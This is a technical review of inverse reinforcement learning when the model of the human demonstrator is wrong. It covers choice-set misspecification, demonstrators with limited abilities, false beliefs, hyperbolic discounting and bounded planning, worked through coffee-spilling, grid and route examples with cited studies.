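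Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. An error counts as harmless if the inferred reward is certain to have the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

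A learner that assumes each action is a Boltzmann-rational choice based on long-run value finds a reward with the right best policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To get the whole ranking of policies right, the demonstrator must be Boltzmann-rational, although the learner can be wrong about the rationality parameter β. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has neither guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

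The coffee user fails the weaker condition. The actions that keep the cup level are the best ones, and the user never manages them.

None of the standard models is robust to an error about the discount factor or the dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are nearly unrelated. It proves that if the learner has the discount factor or the dynamics even slightly wrong, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. This contradicts Skalse and Abate's 2022 suspicion that a small error of this kind would do only a little damage.

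Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps in a way that can leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose a person can go to a destination directly or through a halfway point, and discounts by 0.90 per step. The reward for reaching the halfway point is then raised by 900, and the reward for the step after it is lowered by 1,000. Since 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, the changes cancel and the person behaves as before. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the second change at −910, so the halfway route looks worse by 10. If the learner originally preferred the halfway route by less than 10, it now prefers the direct one. An observer cannot tell from the person's behaviour which of the two rewards they have, even though the learner would act differently on each.

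Errors about dynamics work in a similar way, and one of Skalse and Abate's examples resembles a clumsy demonstrator teaching a precise robot. On a grid that wraps around at the borders, a demonstrator who tries to move right slips and goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other directions slip similarly. Consider two rewards with these values, chosen here for illustration:

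- One gives 3 for a move straight right, −3 for a move straight left and 0 for anything else.
- The other gives −3 for straight right and 3 for each right-hand diagonal, with the opposite signs on the left.

Under both rewards, the slipping demonstrator earns an average of 1 for trying to move right and −1 for trying to move left. A robot that never slips earns 3 for moving right under one reward and −3 under the other.

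In principle, even a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference, because someone who barely prefers tea to coffee acts almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee to tea. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not prevent this, since shaping can make a reward larger without strengthening the preference.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of badly matched rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee. The discounting example depends on rewards of about 1,000 that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out unlikely rewards in advance could avoid some of the problems, provided the true reward is not among them. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength was often good enough, which suggests that typical errors may be much milder than the worst ones. Skalse and Abate (2024)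 also point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that accuracy matters less when the reward is used only to imitate someone.

Villin and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for small errors. They assume that the demonstrator behaves in every environment as if they had a reward close to the true one. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective. It also covers a learner that uses the wrong β, since that amounts to rescaling the reward. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from the error due to limited data. This is reassuring when the demonstrator is nearly competent, but it is a weak guarantee for a learner meant to do much better than the person it watched.

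### When the regularity is a rule

Researchers on constraint inference use the same kind of recordings to look for rules the learner should follow. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that the learner already knows the reward, and search for states, actions or features that the demonstrator treated as forbidden. They use a Boltzmann model over the permitted trajectories, so forbidding something the demonstrator never did removes alternatives and makes the recorded trajectories more probable. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the constraint that removes the most probability from unobserved trajectories, and stops when the gain becomes small.

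On the grid with reward A, forbidding the centre removes four of the six equally likely routes. Each edge walk becomes three times as probable, so a set of five becomes 243 times as probable, the same factor that favoured B over A. The stopping rule also matters, because if all five walks went along the top edge, forbidding the left-hand side as well would make them another 32 times as probable, even though the demonstrator may have had no reason to avoid it.

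*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik et al., 2021) extended the idea to continuous environments by training a neural network to represent the constraints, then applied the learned constraints to agents with different bodies or rewards. The user would want this transfer if the constraint came from a wet floor, but if it came from a restrictive joystick, the transfer would impose the demonstrator's handicap on a robot that does not share it.

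Gaurav and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, infer limits on an average instead of outright bans. A driver, for example, might sometimes come close to another car, but no more than a certain number of times per trip on average. They also take the reward as given. Because the reward is known, all these methods can attribute a departure from the best unconstrained behaviour to something other than preference. They assume the cause is a rule, though it could also be an inability, and knowing the reward isn't enough to distinguish the two.

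### What can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann do not regard their theorem as a reason to give up. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not derive from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable reward or a reasonable way of pursuing it. A learner could use such assumptions together with several kinds of evidence:

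- Known capabilities. If an engineer records which movements the joystick permits, the learner knows whether to use the ratio of 243 to 1 or 1 to 1. This helps only if the record includes the limits that matter, and a joystick's manual does not list the user's tremor.
- Known tasks. The researcher can ask the demonstrator to reach the goal by way of the centre. If they try and fail, the learner has evidence of a limit, which it can take into account elsewhere. This assumes that they understood the request and that the same limit applies in other tasks.
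- Rankings. The demonstrator can compare recordings of a centre route and an edge route, including routes they could not steer themselves. Someone with reward A has no preference between them, while someone with reward B prefers the edge. A false belief about the centre could distort the ranking just as it distorts the walk.
- Declared skill. If experienced operators cross the centre and self-described beginners do not, the beginners' avoidance probably reflects a lack of skill. The inference depends on honest labels and on both groups wanting the same thing.
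- Behaviour after a limit is lifted. With an unrestricted joystick, a demonstrator who has reward A and chooses at random crosses the centre two times out of three. A single deliberate crossing counts heavily against both a dislike of the centre and a rule against it.

Improvement with practice can provide similar evidence. If a demonstrator begins to cross the centre as they get used to the controls, they probably walked along the edge earlier because they were inexperienced. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning, and notes that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people assumed their policy stayed fixed.

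In the poker example, the way a player decides may show what she wants. A player who uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning probably wants the money, while one who calls because her opponent seems sure to win probably wants him to have it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short computer programs whose variables have descriptive names. To do the same with a human brain, one would first have to know what its internal signals represent.

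Behaviour is harder to interpret when it stays the same after a limit is removed. If the demonstrator gets an unrestricted joystick and still walks along the edges, the old joystick no longer directly explains the route. The demonstrator may dislike the centre, be following a rule, or have kept a habit from when the edges were the only routes available.

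## Inference from what the demonstrator could have done

On the grid, the restrictive joystick mattered because it limited the walks the demonstrator could have taken. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) built a general account of reward learning around such sets of possible actions in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

Behaviour is called a reward-rational choice if a learner can model it as an approximately best pick from a set of options. These options can include sentences or button presses, which a reward function cannot score directly, so the model needs a grounding function ψ that translates each option into a robot trajectory. Under the same Boltzmann formula as before, the probability of option c is exp(β · r(ψ(c))) divided by the sum of the same quantity over the whole choice set. ψ leaves a demonstration unchanged because it is already a trajectory.

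Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could either press the button or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The press is therefore evidence that standing still was better. If pressing had been the only option, the formula would give it a probability of 1 under every reward, and the learner would infer nothing from it.

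The learner can work out what an instruction means in the same way, by considering what else the person might have said. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still could have told it to do that.

A learner that asks a person which of two recordings they prefer knows the choice set exactly, but a demonstration comes with no record of the alternatives. The usual assumption is that the person chose among all possible trajectories. Jeon and colleagues see this assumption as an advantage because it makes one demonstration count as a comparison with a huge number of alternatives. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most useful feedback when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later. But they warn that the learner may be wrong about a choice set that nobody observes.

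### The same spill, two conclusions

The coffee user shows how much depends on the choice set. Suppose the user can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee, and demonstrates a 75% spill. The learner considers two rewards equally likely at first. Under "keep it upright" the reward is the share of the coffee that stays in the cup, and under "spill it" the reward is the share that leaves the cup. With β = 5, each possible outcome contributes the following amounts to the formula:

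| Coffee spilled | exp(5r) under "keep it upright" | exp(5r) under "spill it" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 148.4 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 42.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 75% (demonstrated) | 3.5 | 42.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 148.4 |

A learner that assumes the user could have produced any of the five outcomes divides by each column's total, which is 207.6 in both cases. The demonstration has probability 1.7% under "keep it upright" and 20.5% under "spill it", so the learner gives "keep it upright" a probability of about 8%.

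A learner that knows the user could spill only 75% or 100% divides by the sum of the last two rows. The demonstration now has a probability of 78% under "keep it upright" and 22% under "spill it", so the learner gives "keep it upright" a probability of about 78%.

The numerators are the same in both calculations and favour "spill it" by 12 to 1. The denominators cancel when there are five options, but with two options they favour "keep it upright" by about 43 to 1, because someone who liked spills and could empty the cup would probably have emptied it.

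More demonstrations make the learner more confident in whichever conclusion its assumed choice set supports. After three 75% spills, the probability of "keep it upright" is about 0.06% if the learner assumes the demonstrator had five options and 98% if it assumes two.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example from a supermarket. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is also available. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

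Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by comparing the learner's assumed choice set with the demonstrator's real one. They also ask whether the demonstrator really had the best option in the two sets combined, judged by the true reward. They leave out cases where the demonstrator does something outside the assumed set, since the learner can then see that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Five classes remain:

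| Class | Error in the assumed set | Did the demonstrator have the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Adds options the demonstrator lacked | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Adds options the demonstrator lacked | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

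The peanuts belong in B2, and so does the coffee user when the learner assumes that they could have kept the cup level.

The regret figures come from four simulated grids of 20 by 20 cells, with lava in some cells and a goal in the bottom right corner. The learner knew the value of the goal but had to infer the weights on touching lava and on each step. For each grid, Freedman and colleagues collected every route that was best under at least one candidate reward. They then drew random pairs of real and assumed sets from these routes, with six pairs per class on each grid, or 24 per class in total. The simulated demonstrator took the best route in the real set, and the learner applied the Boltzmann formula to the assumed set.

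Regret here is the true return of a learner that knows the real choice set, minus the true return of a learner that assumes the wrong one. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes leads to a better policy by luck.

The median regret was 0 in every class, so a wrong choice set usually did not change the learner's policy enough to matter. The averages depended on a minority of cases. Regret ranged from about −1.0 to 1.6 in B2 and from about −1.0 to 24.7 in B3, where the largest value accounts for half of the mean. With 24 cases per class, all five means are within two standard errors of zero. The averages alone are therefore weak evidence that any class is harmful, and the argument against B3 depends more on how it misleads the learner.

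Exchanging the real and assumed sets turns A1 into A2 and A2 into A1. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the demonstrator would make the same choice from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely in either order. Every harmful error then has an equally likely counterpart that helps by the same amount. In practice, engineers do not choose sets at random. If they always assume that the demonstrator could have done anything the robot can do, their errors all go in the same direction and do not cancel.

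### How the inferred reward can reverse

The largest errors occur when the demonstration is the worst option in the set of options the learner assumes were available. In one example, the demonstrator has only two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set omits the other poor route but includes shorter routes with less lava that the demonstrator could not take. The learner therefore infers that the demonstrator wants to touch lava and take a long time, when the demonstrator actually wants to avoid lava and finish quickly. Skalse and Abate cite this work as showing that assuming the wrong choice set can be catastrophic.

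Only B3 allows this. In the A classes, the demonstrator has the best option and takes it. In B2, the assumed set contains all the demonstrator's real options, so if the demonstrator had a choice, the set includes at least one option worse than the demonstration. When Freedman and colleagues added the other poor route to the learner's set, the learner correctly inferred a dislike of lava but still wrongly inferred a liking for long routes.

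In the coffee example, removing the 100% spill from the five options lowers the probability of "keep it upright" from 8% to 2%. The probability is low even with the spill included because three of the other options are better than the demonstration and only the spill is worse. An error in B2 can therefore also lead to the wrong reward.

In a further simulation with a more realistic limit, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The learner treated the goal as one feature among several, so it also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The demonstrator took a long route through lava to reach the goal. The learner assumed that the demonstrator had considered and rejected the lava-free route, and therefore inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

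### Assuming that the demonstrator could do less

Jonnavittula and Losey start from the view that a learner will always get the choice set somewhat wrong, since people's physical abilities and skill with a joystick vary so much. They ask whether it is safer to assume too many options or too few. For their proofs they assume that the demonstrator always picks the best available trajectory, that the assumed set contains the demonstration and that no two trajectories have the same reward. Each candidate reward then either makes the demonstration certain or makes it impossible. They prove four propositions:

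- A learner that assumes too many options is at least as confident as one that knows the real choice set, while a learner that assumes too few is at most as confident. An extra option can rule out a reward but cannot bring one back.
- In the worst case, a learner that assumes too many options becomes certain of the wrong reward. The added options may include one that is better than the demonstration under the true reward, which would rule the true reward out.
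- In the worst case, a learner that assumes too few options learns nothing. If its set contains only the demonstration, every reward explains it equally well.
- Waiting for demonstrators to reveal their whole choice set takes too long, because people trying to teach a task rarely show the worst they can do.

The fourth result allows for random mistakes. If the person has n possible trajectories with rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that N demonstrations include a particular trajectory with reward 0 is at most

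1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]^N

For a user who can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, with β = 5, this is at most 29% after 50 demonstrations.

The argument for small sets is that they cannot rule out the true reward if the demonstrator chooses without error. A trajectory that is the best of everything the demonstrator could do is also the best of any subset that includes it.

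### Making worse versions of the demonstration

A small set still needs some alternatives, or the learner learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey generate them by altering the demonstrations in three ways that they expect to be within the person's abilities:

- Noisier versions add small random deformations to the trajectory, as if the user had slipped more often.
- Sparser versions stay close to the demonstration but use less joystick input, as if the user had paid less attention.
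- Steadier versions also stay close, but change the input less from one moment to the next.

The learner finds the sparser and steadier versions by optimisation. Let ξ be the demonstrated trajectory, U a sequence of joystick inputs u₁, u₂ and so on, and g(U) the trajectory those inputs produce. A sparser version minimises

‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · ‖U‖₁²

where ‖U‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the inputs. A steadier version replaces the second term with λ · Σ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖². In both cases, a larger λ allows the alternative to differ more from the demonstration. The learner puts the demonstrations and their altered versions into the choice set, then applies the Boltzmann formula.

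Keeping a cup level takes many small corrections. If the user had made fewer, the cup would have tipped further and spilled more. The user's actual demonstration is the most level of the trajectories they could have produced, so the learner infers that the user wants the cup upright.

This works only if less effort or attention produces a result the user would like less. Suppose instead that a tremor in the user's hand causes much of the spill. A steadier version of the inputs might spill only 50%, and the algorithm would add it to the choice set even though the user could not have produced it. If the set contained only the 50% and 75% spills, the learner would give "keep it upright" a probability of 22%. The algorithm would have added an option the user lacks and omitted the full spill, which they could have produced, so the error belongs in B3. Starting from the user's own demonstrations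 therefore does not guarantee that the user could have produced every option in the assumed set.

### Tests in simulation and with a joystick

Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on simulated users in four environments, each with a different limit:

- In one, the user steered a point towards a goal while avoiding lava, but could see only a short distance ahead.
- In another, the user balanced a pole on a cart and could change the input only so often, to imitate human reaction time.
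- The same limit applied to a user landing a spacecraft on the moon.
- The last user guided three cars through an obstacle course but could control only one car at a time.

They compared three methods with an ideal learner that knew the real choice set. Standard Bayesian IRL assumed that the user could have given any demonstration. The second method used only noisier versions of the demonstrations as alternatives, an idea from work that ranks demonstrations by how much noise they contain. The third method was their own. They varied how reliably the simulated users chose and gave each learner a short list of candidate rewards. Their method inferred the intended reward from the limited demonstrations. Standard IRL was more confident than the ideal learner, and the other two methods, which used smaller choice sets, were less confident, as the first proposition predicts.

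In a study with people, ten students used a joystick with two axes to teach a robot arm with seven joints. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of every task. The researchers made the tasks impossible to demonstrate properly:

- To drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, the arm had to rotate, but students could control only the position of its hand.
- Students had to stack a marker precisely while the system added noise to the arm's motion.
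- When students carried a cup of coffee, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

Neither standard IRL, which reproduced what the students had shown, nor the method that used only noisier versions of the demonstrations recovered what the students wanted. The full method came closer to the true reward weights and produced nearly optimal trajectories. Regret in this study was the difference in true return between the best possible trajectory and the one the robot learned. In a survey, students also rated the full method higher than the other two by statistically significant margins.

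These results show that the method can work with real joystick input, but the sample was small. The researchers also imposed the students' handicaps and knew the intended reward of each task. Jonnavittula and Losey say that some of the method's settings, such as λ, may need tuning for each environment. A user at home has no reference reward to tune them against.

### Large sets or small ones?

Freedman and colleagues instead suggest leaning towards a large assumed set, because this makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely, and mean regret in A2 was slightly negative.

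B3 can occur only if the learner's assumed set of options both omits some that the demonstrator had and includes some that it did not have. The learner can avoid this by including every option or by including only those the demonstrator certainly had. To choose between these approaches, the learner needs to know which extra options the larger set would contain.

If the demonstrator had the best option, adding options they lacked is an A2 error. In the grids, this gave slightly lower regret than leaving out options they had, which is an A1 error (−0.04 against 0.04). But a constrained demonstrator lacks options that are better than anything they can do. The robot can keep the cup level and the user cannot, so a set containing everything the robot can do leads to a B2 error. A set that only leaves out some of the user's options leads to an A1 error, assuming the user makes the best choice available.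 Regret was 0.228 for B2 and 0.04 for A1, which favours the small set when the demonstrator is constrained.

The evidence for this is weak. The difference of 0.19 is only slightly larger than its standard error, which is about 0.16 if the cases are independent. The sets were also random selections of routes, which Freedman and colleagues call an unrealistic model of people. The joystick study supports the claim more directly, but it also shows that a small set is not enough, since the method with only noisier alternatives did worse than the one that also had sparser and steadier versions.

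The learner also cannot simply leave out every option that is better than the demonstration. Which options are better depends on the true reward, which the learner is trying to infer. If it leaves out all trajectories that spill less than the demonstration, it has already assumed that the user wanted to spill as little as possible.

### Why the two studies disagree about confidence

The studies also reach opposite conclusions about confidence. Both measure the learner's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief and compare it with that of a learner that knows the real set of options. In the grids, learners that assumed too few options (A1) tended to be overconfident, and those that assumed too many (A2 and B2) tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse, that assuming too few options makes a learner underconfident and assuming too many makes it overconfident.

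Their proof assumes that demonstrators choose without error, whereas the learner in the grids allows for random mistakes. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose someone can carry a cup in three ways, and the learner considers two possible rewards:

| Option | Reward for avoiding spills | Reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, no spill (demonstrated) | 1 | 1 |
| Slow, no spill | 1 | 0 |
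| Fast, with a spill | 0 | 1 |

With β = 5 and all three options in the set, the demonstration has a probability of about 50% under each reward, because one alternative is just as good and the other is much worse. If both rewards were equally likely before the demonstration, they remain equally likely after it.

Now suppose the learner leaves the slow option out of the assumed set. If the person cares about spills, the only remaining alternative is bad, so the probability of the demonstration rises to 99%. If they care about speed, it stays at 50%. The learner therefore gives a 67% probability to the reward for avoiding spills, which rises to 89% after three such demonstrations. Removing the option has made the learner more confident in this reward, which is the wrong one if the person actually cares about speed.

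The result is different if the person always chooses the best option and, under each reward, the demonstrated option is very slightly better than the one it previously tied with. The person is then certain to choose the demonstrated option under either reward, whether or not the slow option is in the set, so the learner's belief stays at 50%, as the proof requires.

Random choice does not always support the grids' conclusion. In the coffee example, the learner that wrongly assumes five options assigns a 92% probability to the user wanting to spill the coffee, while the learner with the correct set assigns a 78% probability to the user not wanting to. In the four joystick-style simulations, assuming too many options also led to overconfidence, although those users made random mistakes. When choices are noisy, no general rule links the size of the assumed set to the learner's confidence, so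 that confidence is a poor guide to whether the set is right.

### Estimating what a particular person can do

If the learner could find out what a particular person can do, it would not need to assume that people can do everything, or very little. Some newer methods for imperfect demonstrators do not try to find this out. For example, Li and colleagues infer a reward for progress through states without estimating which actions were available to the demonstrator.

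*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) also uses nearby alternatives, but learns a policy instead of a reward. For each recorded action, the method treats every action within a radius Δ as one the person might have meant. It then looks for a policy that acts consistently in each state while staying close to these actions. The designer sets Δ, making it larger for inexperienced users. In tests with data from simulated users and 20 people, the method generally learned better policies than other approaches that rely only on recordings. It suits errors that vary, such as occasionally missing an air-hockey puck, but is unlikely to correct a tilt that appears in every recording.

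Researchers studying human-robot teamwork estimate abilities more directly. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, describe a person who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may prefer this division of labour or be unable to lift the object. Their method represents abilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as "can pick things up in the kitchen", and assumes the robot already knows the goal and the reward.

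After each task, the method draws 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities and simulates how the robot and the partner would do the task under each. It keeps the lists that produce behaviour similar to what happened. If more than half of the kept lists include an ability, the robot assumes that the partner has it. The robot then uses this estimate of the partner's abilities to plan the next task.

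In a simulated household with 20 possible abilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. Tisnikar and colleagues compared these estimates with two simpler assumptions that resemble the large and small choice sets. An optimistic robot assumed that its partner could do everything and never revised this assumption. A pessimistic robot assumed that its partner had only the abilities it had seen them use, and it learned more slowly than a robot using the new method. Initial pessimism did less lasting harm than optimism here because the pessimistic robot kept updating its estimate.

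Real people were harder to model. Fifteen participants played a cooking game in which the researchers had disabled some of their actions, producing 225 recordings. The original method compared each recording with a single simulated plan and often rejected every list, because people did the task differently from the planner. A revised version simulated up to 50 varied plans for each list and accepted the list if any plan was close to the recording. For three types of restricted player, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39, and from 0.46 to 0.27.

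Varied simulations fixed much of the original method's failure, but the estimates are still poor if these errors are shares of the game's ten abilities, as they appear to be. One type of player could not handle any of the three vegetables. Assuming that this player could do everything would have got three of the ten abilities wrong, an error of 0.30. The revised method's error was only slightly lower, at 0.29.

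*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) poses a similar problem in which the limits are physical. A helper robot watches another robot that has unknown limits on its joint ranges, speeds or directions of movement, and then has to work with it on a new task. The helper knows the goal of every task it watches, so it can attribute odd movements to the other robot's physical limits rather than to a different goal.

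In principle, a learner could estimate the demonstrator's abilities and use that estimate as the choice set when it infers rewards from tasks with unknown goals. The estimate would have to be more accurate than those from the cooking game, because wrongly adding a single option, such as a level cup, can reverse the inferred reward. Estimating abilities and preferences together is even harder, and Tisnikar and colleagues leave it to future work.

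## Demonstrators with false beliefs or short planning horizons

If a demonstrator misses the best route because of a false belief or shallow planning, a learner can model the person's beliefs and planning and infer these together with the reward. It could instead remove the overlooked routes from the choice set, but it would first need to know which routes those were.

Let r be the reward, b the demonstrator's beliefs and k their way of planning, such as how many steps they look ahead. If the learner's initial guesses about the three are independent, then

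P(r, b, k | actions) ∝ P(actions | r, b, k) · P(r) · P(b) · P(k)

To find the first factor on the right, the learner simulates someone with that reward, those beliefs and that way of planning. It then sums over b and k to find how probable each reward is. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version for beliefs that change. Each action depends on the goal and the current belief and changes the world, and the new state of the world changes the belief. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bayesian theory of mind as a framework that treats people as planners who may act on false beliefs.

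### A shortcut the demonstrator does not know about

Suppose someone walks to the station along a street, which takes six minutes. A shortcut through a courtyard takes three. Each minute reduces their reward by 1, but the street may add a bonus if they enjoy its shop windows. The learner initially considers bonuses of 0 and 4 equally likely, so the expected bonus is 2. A robot guiding this person should take the street only if the expected bonus is above 3, because the street takes three minutes longer.

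If the learner assumes that the person knows both routes and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it calculates the probability that the person takes the street with and without the bonus. With no bonus, the street returns −6 and the shortcut −3, so the probability is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−3)), or 4.7%. With a bonus of 4, the street returns −2 and the probability is 73%. One walk along the street is therefore about 15 times as likely with the bonus as without it. The expected bonus rises to 3.8, and the robot takes the street.

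The learner might instead allow a 30% chance that the person has never heard of the shortcut and so is certain to take the street. The walk then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.047 = 0.33 without the bonus and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.73 = 0.81 with it. The expected bonus rises only to 2.8, so the robot takes the shortcut.

More walks widen the gap between the two learners. Five walks along the street favour the bonus by about 870,000 to 1 if the learner assumes that the person knows the shortcut. If the learner allows that the person may not know it, the same walks lower the expected bonus from 2.8 to 2.4. Even someone who liked the street would take the shortcut about a quarter of the time if they knew about it, so five walks along the street raise the probability that the person does not know about it to 80%.

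A task with a known reward helps even more. Suppose the learner once saw this person take the street on an errand where only speed mattered. The probability that the person doesn't know the shortcut then rises from 30% to 90%. A later walk to the station provides almost no evidence about the bonus, so the learner's estimate of it stays at about 2.1.

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and be certain that the person doesn't know the shortcut when they do. It then gives every walk along the street a probability of 1 under both rewards, so the expected bonus stays at 2 and the robot keeps leading a person who loves shop windows through the courtyard.

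### Ignorance and temptation

Evans and colleagues infer a person's beliefs together with their hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 per day, $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.4 today and $100 in 30 days about 3.2, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so they take the $100.

Alice, who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up eating donuts, is naive, meaning that she does not foresee this change. Evans and colleagues also describe Beth, who has similar preferences but foresees the change and takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. A learner that leaves temptation out of its model has to attribute Beth's detour to noise or a preference for long walks.

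The learner has a map and data on which restaurants are open. It tries combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount strength, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting) within fixed ranges, and computes how well each explains the walks. In one test, a walker chose donuts on two of three outings and took Beth's detour to the café on the other. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. When the model left out time inconsistency, it inferred that the walker preferred donuts.

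Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% (±7 points) thought the walker preferred the café. This is compatible with an even split, so it only weakly supports the model's answer. The walker was invented, so there was no true preference to check against, and human judgement served as the standard.

In another experiment, 31 people explained a walk like Alice's and 40 explained one like Beth's in their own words. The three kinds of explanation people gave most often also ranked as the three most plausible under the model, and they included false beliefs, such as not knowing that another donut shop was closer. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences, both in how often people gave it and in its plausibility under the model. It can explain these walks only if the café is better than the donuts by an amount within a narrow range.

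### Mistaken beliefs about how the controls work

Some false beliefs, such as one about a shop, affect a single decision, but a false belief about how a joystick works affects every movement made with it. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers a person's internal dynamics, meaning what they believe their actions will do.

Their method first needs demonstrations of tasks whose rewards the learner already knows. It searches for internal dynamics T under which the person's actions make sense, using

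Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here Q is the long-run value that the person expects from an action, and V(s′) = log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)) summarises the values of the actions available next. The person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). Ordinary methods for learning dynamics use the state that actually followed each action, but this method cannot, because the person may have expected a different state. Once the learner has estimated T, it keeps T fixed while it infers the rewards of new tasks.

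One known task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. If someone is always trying to reach the same target, their actions are consistent with believing that every button leads straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some real action could produce, which assumes the person's only error is mistaking one action for another. This helped when the person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

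Reddy and colleagues simulated users on a 49-cell grid who had the direction buttons mixed up. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) failed to learn useful rewards from these users, but IRL learned accurate rewards when it used the users' inferred beliefs about the dynamics. Fitting the rewards and those beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first on known tasks. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem.

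Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person gave five demonstrations for each of nine landing sites. The dynamics of a slower game best explained their actions. To assist a player, the software worked out which state the player expected to reach and chose the action that would actually lead there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

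These results are stronger evidence that the assistance works than that users misunderstand the physics. Someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version. They tested reward inference only on simulated users. The method also requires the real dynamics and assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, so it suits a practised operator better than a beginner who is still learning what the buttons do.

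### Plans that stop too early

Even a person with accurate beliefs may not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze with locked doors, where each key works once. An agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, without planning which keys it will need, and gets stuck. An observer can still tell that it wanted the blue gem.

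In one model, the agent draws a random limit on how many states it can examine, searches until it reaches that limit, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The learner keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends each guess as the agent moves, and gives more weight to those that match the agent's actions. Boltzmann-rational models instead place the randomness in the choice of actions. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, a Boltzmann learner treated the reversal as a likely slip and kept favouring the wrong gem as the agent's goal.

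On ten paths, the model's goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann learner that had seen the complete paths in advance. The model also identified the right goal more often than this learner in three of four planning domains when half of the path was visible, but less often in all four when three quarters was visible (74% against 80% in the maze, for example). A Boltzmann learner that had not seen the complete paths in advance did much worse in three domains, largely because its computation of the best policies failed to converge.

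The learner needs a full description of the environment, a planning algorithm and a list of possible goals, which had between 3 and 20 entries in these tests. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes the need for such a list when a robot learns to imitate from a few demonstrations. It writes candidate goals as short computer programs and checks them against a limited planner for tasks and movements.

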